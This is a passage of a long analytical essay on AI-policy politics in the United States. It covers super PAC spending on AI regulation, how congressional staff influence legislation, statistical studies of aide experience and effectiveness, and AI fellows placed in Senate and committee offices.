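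Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) says that the group cannot use either gift to influence any candidate's election, although Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had presented the first as support for candidates. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic's money can pay for public education and policy work, freeing other donors' money for elections. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so the July gift brought the total above $100 million. Anthropic had then given just under 40 percent of the total, rather than the half that Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported.

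The law does not require Public First Action to name its donors. One known donor is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page from White's own project, reports that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its business. Anthropic replies that effective regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should spare smaller developers.

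### Frightening and reassuring other politicians

An industry attack on one candidate can be effective even if it doesn't change the election result, because other politicians are watching. A member considering sponsoring an AI-safety bill has to weigh the good it might do against the chance of facing millions of dollars in hostile advertising. If 40 members were considering such a bill, for example, a $3 million campaign against one candidate might persuade ten of them to avoid the subject.

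Neyman thinks Leading the Future attacked Bores for this reason. It named him its main target in November 2025 and had spent about $2.5 million on advertisements against him by April. Neyman believes it wanted to "make an example out of him". Bores was the underdog, so the network could take credit for a defeat that was likely anyway.

Advertisements of this kind do not need to mention AI. Eth expected them to focus on subjects that voters care about more, such as healthcare or inflation, since their purpose is to change politicians' incentives. The network's first two only partly fit this description. Gold reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one praised a Texas Republican as a Trump conservative and did not mention AI directly, while the one against Bores criticised him for wanting to regulate AI at the state level. Bores then talked about AI constantly and received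 national coverage as the man AI billionaires were trying to stop. Neyman believes the attacks raised Bores's chances of winning, but he does not conclude that they were a mistake, because they could still frighten other legislators.

Leading the Future describes its work more positively. Its spokesman told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). But its launch announcement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), openly promised to oppose candidates who did not support its agenda, which also serves as a warning to them.

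It is harder to tell whether the warning worked. Neyman heard from friends in Washington that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions for fear of an attack. This evidence is second-hand, comes from people who share his aims, and does not show how many members took the advice. Comparing the AI bills members sponsored before and after the attacks began would be more informative.

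If deterrence does work, a victory for Bores would weaken it. Other legislators would see that a candidate could survive the industry's spending, and Leading the Future would look like what Neyman calls a "paper tiger". He admits that legislators would draw very different lessons from a one-point win and a one-point loss, although the two results would be almost the same evidence about the power of the money.

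The effect on other legislators makes a close race more valuable to donors. Suppose a win would encourage five other legislators to support AI-safety rules and a loss would scare five away. The difference between winning and losing is then ten legislators, so raising the candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point is worth a tenth of a legislator, in addition to the seat itself. But donors who make a race famous also make a defeat more frightening. Transformer predicted that a loss for Bores would make other Democrats more afraid of AI regulation.

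Public First also offers politicians reassurance that does not depend on one race. Carson promises that "no elected official will stand alone" when they support AI safeguards. Members who expect help against an attack have less reason to fear one, so the promise may encourage even those whom Public First never has to defend.

Eth argued that Public First could match its opponent's influence with less money. Polls show most voters want more regulation of AI, so a politician with wealthy donors on both sides can follow the voters. Politicians also already knew AI companies could spend heavily, but a large fund on the other side would surprise them.

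His argument works best if voters care enough about AI to vote on it. Just before the November election, HR NEWS said that voters did not yet rank it among the issues that decided their votes. In exit polls, however, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The question combined the two subjects, so some of these voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

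White expects whichever side wins to use its victories to threaten other candidates. If Public First wins, it could deter politicians from opposing AI-safety rules, just as Leading the Future tries to deter them from supporting such rules. Some politicians would follow the voters, as Eth predicts, but others might decide it is safest to say nothing about AI.

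## How staff influence decisions and where their influence stops

Suppose a legislative assistant to a House member wants a clause requiring AI developers to tell the Commerce Department within three days if someone steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The clause would take a fairly typical path through Congress, and the assistant would have much more freedom at the start than at the end.

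### From the first memo to the vote

The assistant has to notice the problem and write a memo that persuades the office to spend time on it. Even the most junior aides can do this. Sara Hagedorn found in her 2015 doctoral dissertation, which 80,000 Hours quotes, that they develop ideas and present them to the member. In the early 1980s Tim Westmoreland, an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, visited the Centers for Disease Control, where one of the scientists told him that gay men in Los Angeles were dying of an unusual pneumonia. Waxman first learned about AIDS this way. Westmoreland organised Congress's first hearing on the disease in 1982, and years later he helped Waxman with the Ryan White Act, which paid for the care of people with HIV.

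A legislative director who sees no use for the memo can stop it there. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018), which draws on interviews with 18 senior aides, describes weekly meetings where the member and staff set priorities and review the issues constituents have raised most. Few constituents write about stolen model weights, so the assistant would need to give the member another reason to care, such as their seat on the committee that oversees the Commerce Department.

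If an office is interested in an issue, the aide who handles it decides whose calls to return and which experts to invite. Julie Chon worked in finance for six years before moving into policy and joining the Senate Banking Committee's staff. After the 2008 financial crisis, she chose two experts to brief senators and their aides on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset. Their presentations helped the case for strict regulation, which soon went into a draft bill and became an important part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. But an aide can't stop companies from sending their own experts to the same offices, and the committee chair has the most control over who testifies at a hearing.

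The assistant then sets out the options in the memo. These might be compulsory reporting, voluntary reporting, or no change to existing cybersecurity law, and a busy member is unlikely to think of a fourth. The political scientist Richard Hall wrote that much of what members do is "prefigured by the options and information that staffers supply". Montgomery and Nyhan quote this in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* to explain why scholars should not treat aides as mere extensions of their bosses. But a legislative assistant's advice is rarely final, even within the office. The chief of staff or legislative director usually combines the policy advice with the views of constituents and interest groups before making a recommendation. Either can restore an option the assistant left out, and the member can reject every option.

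Drafting gives the assistant more freedom than it might seem, although lawyers write most of the legal language. Bressman and Gluck's *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, a survey of 137 people who draft laws in Congress, describes the lawyers in the Offices of Legislative Counsel as the primary drafters of text. The U.S. Code (2022) requires the House's office to remain impartial on policy, so its lawyers need the assistant to tell them what the clause should do. For example, they need to know whether a leak by an employee counts as theft, whether the three days begin when the theft happens or when the company discovers it, and whether the rule covers a university that trains a small model. Few members would want to settle these questions personally, but a poor answer could leave a rule that companies almost never have to follow.

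The assistant can get help with the wording. According to ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, agency lawyers give congressional staff expert help with drafting, whatever the administration's official position on the bill. Outsiders contribute too. Of the drafters Bressman and Gluck surveyed, 9 percent named academics as significant drafters and 9 percent named individual constituents. An AI researcher can therefore sometimes supply a definition without taking a job in Congress. The member can still change the text before introducing it, and the committee can rewrite or delete it.

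Senator Edward Kennedy estimated that staff do 95 percent of the detailed work of drafting bills and negotiating their final form. But senior aides do much of the negotiating. Montgomery and Nyhan note that dealing with other members' offices and party leaders is often outside a policy aide's job. Senator Mitch McConnell called his deputy chief of staff, Rohit Kumar, "indispensable" to three major deals with Vice President Biden. The assistant in the example might agree to change three days to five, but would need permission to drop the clause in return for another office's support.

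Committee chairs can leave the clause out of a larger bill, and party leaders largely decide whether the bill gets a vote in the House. Brookings' *The new congressional staff* traces leaders' growing power over chairs to 1975, when House Democrats stopped choosing chairs by seniority alone. In 1995 the Republican Speaker effectively took charge of appointing chairs, and the House limited their terms to six years. Wilson Center's *Weak Committees Empower the Partisans* reports that committee staff made up 54 percent of the newspaper Roll Call's 1988 list of the 50 most influential aides, while aides to party leaders and campaign committees made up 76 percent of a later list. These rankings are a rough measure of power, but they are consistent with the changes in House rules. An expert on a committee can still write a good clause, but now depends more on a leadership aide who may know little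 about the subject.

Finally, staff recommend how the member should vote. Members take positions on hundreds or thousands of proposals, so they often have to rely on advice about the obscure ones. A member who disagrees with the advice can vote the other way. By this stage, the clause on stolen weights may be one paragraph in a bill of several hundred pages, and the member has to accept or reject the whole bill.

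### How an agency writes a rule

If the bill passes, it might require the Commerce Department to define "theft" and decide which developers must report. Congress leaves many such decisions to agencies. Claremont McKenna College counts more than 92,000 federal rules between 1995 and 2017, compared with 4,400 laws.

A career official in the department could collect evidence, propose which AI models the rule should cover, read the public's comments and draft the final text. The official has more control over the details than a congressional aide, and probably knows the subject better. But the rule has to stay within the powers the law already gives the department, so an official who notices a danger that no law covers may be able to do little more than report it. A political appointee can rewrite or shelve the draft, and the White House reviews significant rules before an agency issues them.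 Once the rule is published, a court can strike it down if it goes beyond the law, and Congress can repeal it.

### The dispute over agency loss

An aide who chooses the experts, the options and the wording might lead a member to a policy the member would not otherwise have wanted. Political scientists call this agency loss, the gap between what an elected official would want and what staff do or advise on the official's behalf. They have disagreed about its size for half a century.

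In *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973), Kingdon used interviews to study how House members decided their votes on fifteen issues in 1969. He compared seven possible influences, including constituents, party leaders, interest groups and staff, and concluded that aides had little effect on votes, except when they worked for junior members or members from competitive districts. When aides did take part in a decision, their position matched the member's vote strikingly often. Kingdon attributed this mostly to members hiring aides who agreed with them and applicants seeking out members they agreed with. Montgomery and Nyhan report that in the 1989 edition he accepted that staff might influence votes more than he had described, and might also affect which causes a member promoted.

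Michael Malbin did extensive fieldwork in Congress in the 1970s and found that some aides represented their members faithfully, while many others shaped legislation on their own initiative. In 1980 he called powerful aides "unelected representatives" who could distort democracy, though he accepted that Congress could not function without them. Members' personal staffs had grown fivefold since the Second World War, so aides' influence mattered more than it had in earlier Congresses.

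Kingdon and Malbin may both have been right about the work they studied. *Book Reviews : Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, a review of Kingdon's first edition, notes that he concentrated on the final act of voting. By then an aide has fairly little room to change the result, but may already have written half of the bill. David Whiteman's detailed interviews, published in 1995, suggested that staff matter a good deal before the vote, when they gather information and build support for legislation.

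Christine DeGregorio argued that members of Congress deliberately allow staff influence and keep it under control. For *Staff Utilization in the US Congress* (1995), she interviewed committee chairs and their staff directors. She found that chairs controlled how much they delegated in all but the most routine tasks, and gave important work mainly to aides who had proved their loyalty over a relatively long time. These interviews may understate the aides' independence, because chairs and staff directors both have reasons to say that the chair is in charge. *Leadership Appeal in the US House-of-Representatives* (DeGregorio and Snider, 1995) drew on the opinions of 97 outside advocates who had worked on six controversial bills, and identified both aides and members as leaders.

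The dispute is hard to settle because when a member and an aide agree, the member may have hired someone who already shared their view, or the aide may have changed the member's mind. Measuring agency loss requires knowing what the member would have decided with the same information and a different aide. Nobody can observe this directly, although Montgomery and Nyhan found statistical signs of independent staff influence when aides moved between offices.

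Staff can also have a large influence without any agency loss. The member in the example may have no opinion on when the three-day deadline should begin. If the assistant chooses a start date the member would have accepted after an hour's explanation, the assistant has shaped the law and served the member well. Agency loss would occur if the assistant hid a serious objection to the clause because the member might have found it convincing.

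Montgomery and Nyhan give two reasons why agency loss, in which aides pursue goals other than their member's, may have increased. Fundraising now leaves members less time for legislation, and aides increasingly owe their loyalty to the party more than to one politician. McCrain (2020), in *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress*, adds that staff influence depends on how members spend their staff budgets and on what aides want from their careers. For example, an aide who hopes to work for an interest group later has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

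### What senior aides believe about voters

Even a loyal aide can mislead a member by mistake. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tested how well senior aides knew their constituents' opinions. In August 2016 they emailed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in every House and Senate office, and received 101 responses from 91 offices. More than 80 percent of these aides said constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to their advice.

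Each aide estimated what percentage of people in the member's district or state would support each of five policies. The researchers compared the answers with local estimates of public opinion, most of them based on a national survey of about 50,000 people. In the table, a guess is "too low" if the aide underestimated support for the policy.

| Policy | Support across districts and states | Aides' guesses |
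|---|---|---|
| Background checks on gun sales | 73–95% | 91% of aides guessed too low |
| Limits on carbon dioxide | 50–82% | 78% guessed too low |
| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act | 39–69% | Every Democratic aide guessed too low; nearly every Republican guessed too high |
| Higher minimum wage | 57–90% | Nearly all Republican aides guessed too low; Democrats did so on average |
| Infrastructure spending | 72–86% | Nearly all Republican aides guessed too low; Democrats did so on average |

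Many of the errors were large. Local opinion estimates are uncertain, but the carbon estimates had come within about seven percentage points of independent local polls, and 72 percent of the aides who answered the carbon question missed by more than that. The aides had worked in Congress for nine years on average, but those with more experience did no better, and those in close races did not generally do better either. Aides' own opinions predicted their mistakes. On every issue, aides who supported the policy estimated its popularity at 17 to 36 percentage points higher than aides who opposed it.

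Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also found that aides who relied more on business and conservative groups knew less about public opinion than those who relied on unions and other mass-membership groups. This does not establish that the groups misled the aides, because offices may choose groups that already share their views. The researchers also could not separate business groups from conservative ones, because most of the business groups in the survey were conservative.

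One of two experiments that tried to establish cause and effect asked aides to imagine letters about a bill. Of the aides told that the writers worked for a large local company, 62 percent considered the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34 percent of those told that the writers were ordinary constituents and 29 percent of those told that they belonged to a nonprofit citizens' group. Each group contained only 17 to 36 aides, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

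The other experiment dealt with campaign donors. Half of the aides saw four statements about whom they had learned from, and the other half saw the same four plus a fifth, that they had developed a new perspective on a policy after speaking with a group that gave money to their member. Aides reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody had to admit to the sensitive one. The first group agreed with 2.84 statements on average and the second with 3.30, which implies that about 45 percent agreed with the extra statement. The sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from almost none to almost all. Aides who agreed might also have changed their minds because the group had a good argument, not because it had given money.

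The survey measured what aides believed, not what their members believed or whether the aides' beliefs affected any law. Earlier research found that state politicians also overestimate how conservative their constituents are, so a member who ignored the staff might make the same mistakes. Even so, if aides pass on their estimates, members will hear a good deal of misinformation about voters from people who sincerely want to represent those voters. DeGregorio's loyal, long-serving aides would not solve this problem. An AI specialist would be at similar risk of misjudging voters, because someone who has spent years worrying about advanced AI may assume that voters share those worries.

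### What a fellow can do in a year

A congressional aide usually has the most influence over a technical question that few people outside the office follow, especially before anyone has taken a public position. The member has no settled view to defend, and a sensible proposal may meet little opposition. Aides lose most of their influence once party leaders make the issue a priority, voters start watching, or the member has firm views. In 2016, for instance, almost every Republican in Congress supported repealing the Affordable Care Act in principle and almost no Democrat did, so even an excellent memo from an aide could have changed very few votes.

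The member also has to trust the aide, and trust is the hardest of these conditions for a one-year fellow to meet. 80,000 Hours quotes research on former aides who became lobbyists, which found that those with ties to a senator lost an average of 24 percent of their revenue, about $182,000 a year, when that senator left office. They presumably knew as much about policy as before, so clients had been paying largely for the relationship. A fellow starts without that kind of relationship, and the member may have good reason to give the most delicate negotiations to someone else.

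Congressional committees borrow employees from federal agencies to add to their own expertise. In *Don't Sweat the Details!*, Mills and Selin (2017) studied those borrowed between 1997 and 2015. Borrowed officials already know how an agency works, while a machine-learning engineer may have to learn about government and earn the office's trust at the same time. An engineer can still be useful quickly if the office already has a technical problem, as Chon was when the Banking Committee had to write new rules for finance.

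A fellow's timing matters because each Congress lasts two years. Someone who starts in January 2027 will arrive with the new Congress, when offices are choosing their priorities and drafting bills. A fellow who starts a year later may arrive after the main decisions. Even the first fellow could leave before negotiations over a bill finish, and a permanent aide who doesn't understand a clause the fellow worked on might trade it away. Fellows can reduce this risk by explaining their work to permanent staff before they leave, or by taking a permanent job in the office.

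Public attention has changed what an AI specialist can contribute. In 2016 an aide might have had to explain why AI deserved a member's time. By the 2026 elections, voters had noticed AI and super PACs were spending heavily on both sides. Party leaders and donors now have positions on whether federal law should override state AI laws, so a new fellow is unlikely to change a member's mind on that question.

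The details of a law can remain obscure even when its subject is well known. Most people knew about the financial crisis, but few had a view on how to regulate derivatives, and Chon could still influence that part of the law. An AI bill will also need definitions, testing methods and reporting deadlines that most voters will never discuss. Members who must now take a position on AI may be more willing to ask a specialist about these details. Companies will also examine the wording more closely, so the specialist will have to defend definitions that might have gone unchallenged a few years earlier.

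## What statistical studies find about staff and lawmaking

If aides influence legislation as much as interviews suggest, members with better staff should pass more of it. Several political scientists have tested this in the House using employment records. They find that members with experienced staff tend to be more successful lawmakers, but it is much harder to tell how much of that success the staff cause. A member who badly wants to pass laws will probably both work hard on bills and take care to hire good aides, so those bills might have advanced almost as far with worse aides.

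### The legislative effectiveness score

Most of this research relies on the legislative effectiveness score, a measure by Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, who run the Center for Effective Lawmaking. For each two-year Congress, they count how many of a House member's bills reached each of five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the House, and enactment. They count commemorative, ordinary substantive and major bills separately, then combine the fifteen counts into one score. The average member scores 1. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) reports averages of 0.61 for first-term members and 4.66 for committee chairs. Introducing a major bill and seeing it through to enactment adds about one point.

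Volden and Wiseman's score credits only a bill's sponsor. If the clause on stolen model weights ends up in a committee chair's larger bill, the member whose assistant thought of it gets no credit. Amendments, quiet negotiation and blocking other members' bills don't count either, although including amendments barely changes which kinds of member do well. The score also doesn't depend on which way a bill changes policy, so a member who passes a law weakening AI-safety rules scores as highly as one who passes an equally important law strengthening them.

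### Members who shared an aide

Montgomery and Nyhan studied aides who moved from one House member's office to another. An aide who has learned how to get bills through a committee can take that knowledge to the next office, and may stay in touch with former colleagues. The two members should then resemble each other more in effectiveness and how they vote.

The study used employment records for members' personal staff from a commercial database, covering the seven Congresses from 1997 to 2010. Only 12 percent of senior and policy aides held such a job with more than one House member. Fewer than 50 out of nearly 13,000 worked for both a Democrat and a Republican, so the results concern influence within a party.

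To measure the resemblance, Montgomery and Nyhan used a spatial model, a method often applied to places. The price of a house, for example, depends on its size and also on the prices of the houses next door. In this study, two members are neighbours if the same aide worked for both of them during the current Congress or the previous two. The model predicts each member's score like this:

score = ρ × (average score of the member's neighbours) + effects of the member's own position and background + chance

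The number ρ (rho) measures how much neighbours resemble each other. If it is 0.1, a member whose neighbours score one point higher has a predicted score 0.1 points higher. The effects of position and background are those of seniority, committee posts and majority membership when the model predicts effectiveness, and those of party and the district's presidential vote when it predicts voting. The table gives estimates of ρ for all seven Congresses together, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

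| Aides who create a tie | Effectiveness | Voting record |
|---|---|---|
| Senior aides only | 0.043 (0.010 to 0.096) | −0.003 (−0.029 to 0.020) |
| Senior and policy aides | 0.013 (−0.015 to 0.037) | 0.028 (0.013 to 0.047) |

Members who shared a chief of staff or legislative director were more alike in effectiveness. Similarity in voting appeared only when the network also included policy aides, such as legislative assistants. Montgomery and Nyhan suggest that senior aides do more of the negotiating that moves a bill, while policy aides spend more of their time on the hundreds of votes that come before the House. This explanation is plausible, but they did not firmly predict beforehand which aides would matter for which outcome.

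Both effects are small. If one member's score rises by one point, the equivalent of an extra major law, the predicted score of a colleague linked only to that member rises by 0.043. In Montgomery and Nyhan's example, from the Congress of 2003–04, a member's promotion to committee chair would have added 0.44 points to the scores of colleagues linked by staff. But ρ was 0.193 in that Congress, by far the highest of the seven, and the same calculation with the combined estimate gives about 0.08. The model explains roughly 90 percent of the differences between members in voting, nearly all of it through party and district, which leaves little for aides to influence.

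The resemblance might also arise because effective members hire aides from one another, rather than because of the aides' work. Montgomery and Nyhan tested this with junior aides who handled neither policy nor constituents' problems. If hiring habits explained the result, members who shared these aides should also have been similarly effective, but they were not (ρ = −0.016).

Montgomery and Nyhan's second test used senior aides who had not yet moved. An aide can't influence an office before arriving there, so any resemblance at that stage must have another cause. The estimate was 0.027, more than half the size of the main result, with an interval from −0.033 to 0.071. The true figure could therefore be zero or large enough to account for the whole effect. The voting result is even less secure, because the interval for junior aides includes the main estimate. Montgomery and Nyhan accept that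 the similarity comes at least partly from aides and members choosing people who share their views.

Joshua McCrain, then a doctoral student, was more confident in LegBranch's *Convincing evidence that congressional staff do, in fact, matter*, which emphasised the test using junior aides. The test using future moves is more relevant to AI fellowships, because capable members compete much more for senior and specialist aides than for receptionists.

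### How much experience helps

Crosson and colleagues took a more direct approach by counting how long aides had worked in Congress. They used payroll records and staff directories for House members' offices from 1994 to 2013 to identify the aides who worked on legislation and add up their years of service. The average office had about 12 years of combined experience. They also recorded how long each office's longest-serving legislative aide had been in Congress, which averaged just under five years.

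Most of the analysis compares each member's scores in Congresses when they had more experienced staff with the same member's scores in other Congresses. This removes the effect of any difference between members that stays the same throughout their careers, such as natural talent for lawmaking. The table shows how much higher the average score in each group would be with five more years of staff experience.

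| Members | Five more years of combined experience | Five more years for the longest-serving aide |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 3%, not clearly different from zero | 17% |
| Committee chairs | 14% | 36% |
| Members who are not chairs | 2%, not clearly different from zero | 14% |
| First-term members | 11% | No separate estimate |

Committee chairs benefited most by a wide margin. For a chair, three more years of service by the most experienced aide was associated with an extra point, or about one more major law. Chairs can get their own bills through the first stage, so an aide who knows how to manage the later stages is especially useful to them. But the estimate is based on only 123 observations of chairs, compared with more than 2,400 of other members. Chairs also have committee staff, whose experience the study did not measure. If a chair hires good people in both offices, the personal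 aides may get credit for work that the committee staff did.

The main weakness of comparing members with themselves is that their circumstances change. A chair whose committee has to renew a major law will probably pass more legislation that year and has good reason to keep experienced aides. The study's estimate of the aides' effect would then include some of the success that came from the committee's agenda.

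In *Experienced staff promote effective lawmaking*, published in The Hill, Volden and Wiseman describe a study of 529 first-term members of Congress. Eighteen hired legislative staff with no experience of Congress, a handful had aides with more than 20 years of combined experience, and more than 80 percent had aides with between two and 12 years. New members whose aides had 12 years of combined experience scored about 25 percent higher than those whose aides had two, and did about as well as members in their third or fourth term. The benefit was greater for members of the majority party.

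The 25 percent benefit is small in absolute terms because new members have low scores. It amounts to about 0.13 points, or roughly one additional major law for every eight new members. The benefit was similar in a member's second term, but Crosson and colleagues could no longer detect one in the third and fourth terms.

The researchers argue that their method fully answers the objection that keen lawmakers hire better staff, but it does not do so for the first-term results. Each member has only one first term, so the researchers had to compare different members with each other rather than the same member across terms. New members who arrived determined to legislate may have hired experienced aides for that reason. The first-term estimate is also only just distinguishable from zero.

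One of their own examples shows the difficulty. Matt Salmon, an Arizona Republican, returned to the House in 2013 after serving there from 1995 to 2001. He hired an aide with more than a dozen years of experience and scored 1.18, about twice the average for a new member, but he knew how to pass a bill before he hired the aide.

Neither a larger legislative staff nor higher spending on it was associated with higher scores. In *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices*, Crosson, Furnas and colleagues (2021) found that the median House office's spending on legislative staff fell from 27 percent of its allowance in 1995–96 to 18 percent in 2013–14. Both parties made this change, regardless of which held the majority. The researchers attribute it to party leaders taking over more of the lawmaking and to close contests for control of the House, which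 made publicity and constituent service more valuable. If they are right, a good legislative aide may now achieve less in an ordinary member's office than the earlier data suggest.

### Why able aides end up in strong offices

Aides also choose their employers. McCrain studied this in his 2020 dissertation, using House and Senate payroll records from 2001 to 2018. Ambitious aides want interesting policy work and a boss who is unlikely to lose the next election, partly because such experience makes them more valuable to lobbying firms later. As a result, staff of members in competitive districts with frequent turnover had 28 percent less experience than staff of members in similar but safer districts. Offices that spent more on constituent service also attracted less experienced aides and fewer aides with graduate degrees.

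A member in a safe seat who cares about policy therefore has two advantages, the position itself and the aides it attracts. McCrain concludes that studies comparing offices by staff quality are really measuring the tendency of able people to join strong offices. This criticism is too strong for the main comparisons by Crosson and colleagues, which hold a member's lasting advantages constant, but it fully applies to their first-term results. It also applies to McCrain's own earlier finding of a positive link between an office's total staff experience and the member's effectiveness.

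This sorting affects where a fellowship programme's fellows would make the most difference. A senior member with a safe seat can probably recruit a good aide without help. A member in a marginal district may have nobody who understands AI and little chance of hiring someone who does, so a fellow would add more there. But that member also has less time for legislation and could lose the next election.

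### A sudden loss of staff in 1995

The best way to separate an aide's contribution from the member's would be to take staff away from some members at random. The closest case in the literature came in 1995, when Republicans, who had won control of the House in the 1994 elections, abolished all legislative service organizations within days of taking office. These were groups of House members that, since 1979, had been able to use official money and office space to employ shared staff, who produced research and helped coordinate legislation. There were about 30 in 1987, including a Congressional Caucus for Science and Technology.

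*Congressional capacity and the abolition of legislative service organizations* (2018) compares the leaders of these organizations with similar members of their own parties, before and after the abolition. Its difference-in-difference design subtracts the similar members' change from the leaders' change. If, for instance, the leaders fell 50 places in a ranking of effectiveness and the similar members fell 10, the estimated effect of losing the staff would be a fall of 40 places. Unlike hiring an experienced aide, losing these staff was not the leaders' choice.

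The leaders became less effective than their colleagues, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. The estimated fall was 26 places in an analysis that adjusted for committee posts and majority status, and 86 in one that instead matched the leaders with colleagues similar in those respects. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the smaller one would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test.

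The clearest example is the Democratic Study Group, which disbanded soon after it lost its official funding. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that the group's leaders had been considerably better than other Democrats at getting bills out of committee, but lost much of this advantage afterward.

Attributing the fall to the lost staff means assuming that leaders and similar colleagues would otherwise have followed the same path. That is a strong assumption for 1995, when the Democrats had just lost a majority they had held for 40 years and the new leadership was also cutting committee staff and taking power from committee chairs. Democrats who led these groups may have been closer to the old committee chairs than other Democrats were, and so had more to lose when those chairs lost their posts. The leaders also lost office space and an official platform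 along with the staff.

However, the method may understate the loss in one respect, because many of the colleagues in the comparison had also lost some help. Ordinary members of the groups had used the shared research, and the Democratic Study Group alone had 235 members in 1987.

The article gives the best evidence that staff make members more effective, because the members did not choose when they lost their staff. It is weaker evidence of what one more aide would do today, because the shared staff it studied were established experts who served whole groups of members, and the House abolished their jobs more than 30 years ago.

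### What carries over to AI fellows

None of these studies measures technical knowledge, which is a fellow's main qualification. Crosson and colleagues count years worked in Congress, so a machine-learning engineer who has never worked there would add nothing to their measure. Montgomery and Nyhan's list of titles for policy aides includes "fellow", but they do not estimate the effect of fellows separately. McCrain looks at graduate degrees only to see which offices attract people who have them. The evidence favours experience in Congress, which most fellows lack.

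The findings are more relevant to fellows who stay in Congress. According to The Hill, the average legislative aide has been on Capitol Hill for three years. In 2013–14, fewer than a quarter of House members employed a legislative aide with at least ten years of service. A fellow who takes a permanent job and stays for a decade would be unusually valuable for that experience, and would also know about AI. Programmes therefore have good reason to care more about how many former fellows are still in Congress after ten years than about how many they place.

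New members of Congress benefit from experienced aides because they don't yet know how it works. A fellow who is also new to Congress can't teach them this. A new member would probably make better use of a fellow if the office also had a veteran legislative director, who could turn the fellow's technical advice into a bill with some chance of advancing. The studies do not test this combination.

Committee posts may be more promising. Committee chairs gain the most from experienced personal staff, but Montgomery and Nyhan had to leave out committee aides because the records usually did not show which party employed them. *Deep Bench*, a University of Maryland dissertation, provides some of the missing evidence. It reports that policy aides on committees are important for producing major bills and getting them out of committee, while better-connected senior aides are essential for getting them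 through the House. It also finds that when members assign their most important issues, they often value connections more than long service. A fellow can build connections faster than a long record, particularly if their programme's former fellows already work in other offices and can help.

Larger staffs showed no benefit, so an office does not necessarily gain from a fellow just because the labour is free. This evidence isn't decisive, because a fellow paid from outside takes nothing from the office's budget, and House payroll records leave out people the House does not pay.

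Even on the generous assumption that a fellow's technical knowledge is worth as much to a new member as ten years of staff experience, the member's score would rise by about 0.13 points over two years. That is roughly an eighth of a major law, on an unspecified subject, and few donors would fund a fellowship for that alone. The fellow would have to justify the cost mainly by improving the content of AI legislation, including bills that other members sponsor, or by helping to stop a harmful bill. The effectiveness score does not measure any of this work.

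Fellowship programmes could collect better evidence themselves. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so each year some offices make an offer to a fellow who chooses another office. Researchers could compare the offices that got a fellow with those that were turned down, looking at the AI bills and amendments each proposed over the following Congress, how much of their wording became law, and what independent experts thought of it. All these offices would have wanted an AI specialist, which removes much of the difference in motivation that complicates the existing research. But fellows may have preferred stronger offices, so the comparison would also need to account for each member's seniority, committee posts and earlier work on AI.

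## What AI specialists have done in staff posts

None of the statistical studies covers AI specialists, so the best evidence on them comes from individual cases. The weakest cases show only that a specialist worked in an office while it produced an AI policy. Better ones show that the specialist worked on the policy, and the strongest give some reason to think the policy would have been different without that person. Few cases are that strong, partly because aides usually let their bosses take the credit.

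### Fellows in Senate offices and on committees

In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) found Horizon fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow had joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal had recently proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI.

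The offices gave different accounts of these fellows. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's spokesperson said his fellow specialised in biosecurity and had limited involvement in AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its AI fellow had worked mainly on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds chip manufacturing and research. The aide said the committee had since hired the fellow full-time.

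The Commerce Committee's fellow worked on a relevant policy, while Blumenthal's fellow is known only to have been in his office. Photographs show two fellows, from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices, at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. They had access to important meetings, but they may only have taken notes.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, also hosted a Horizon fellow. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon's profile of her mentioned work "supporting export controls", and she received an offer to stay in government afterwards. The profile is good evidence that she worked on the policy. But "supporting" could mean drafting a bill, preparing a hearing or summarising research, and the newspaper does not credit her with any particular clause.

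The committee would probably have favoured strict controls without her. Michael McCaul, its chair until January 2025, was still arguing for them more than a year later. His office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026) describes his bill to make the Commerce Department refuse licences for sensitive technology by default. A technically trained fellow might have helped such a member choose which chips to restrict or how to close a loophole, but is unlikely to have given him the idea of strict controls.

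### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

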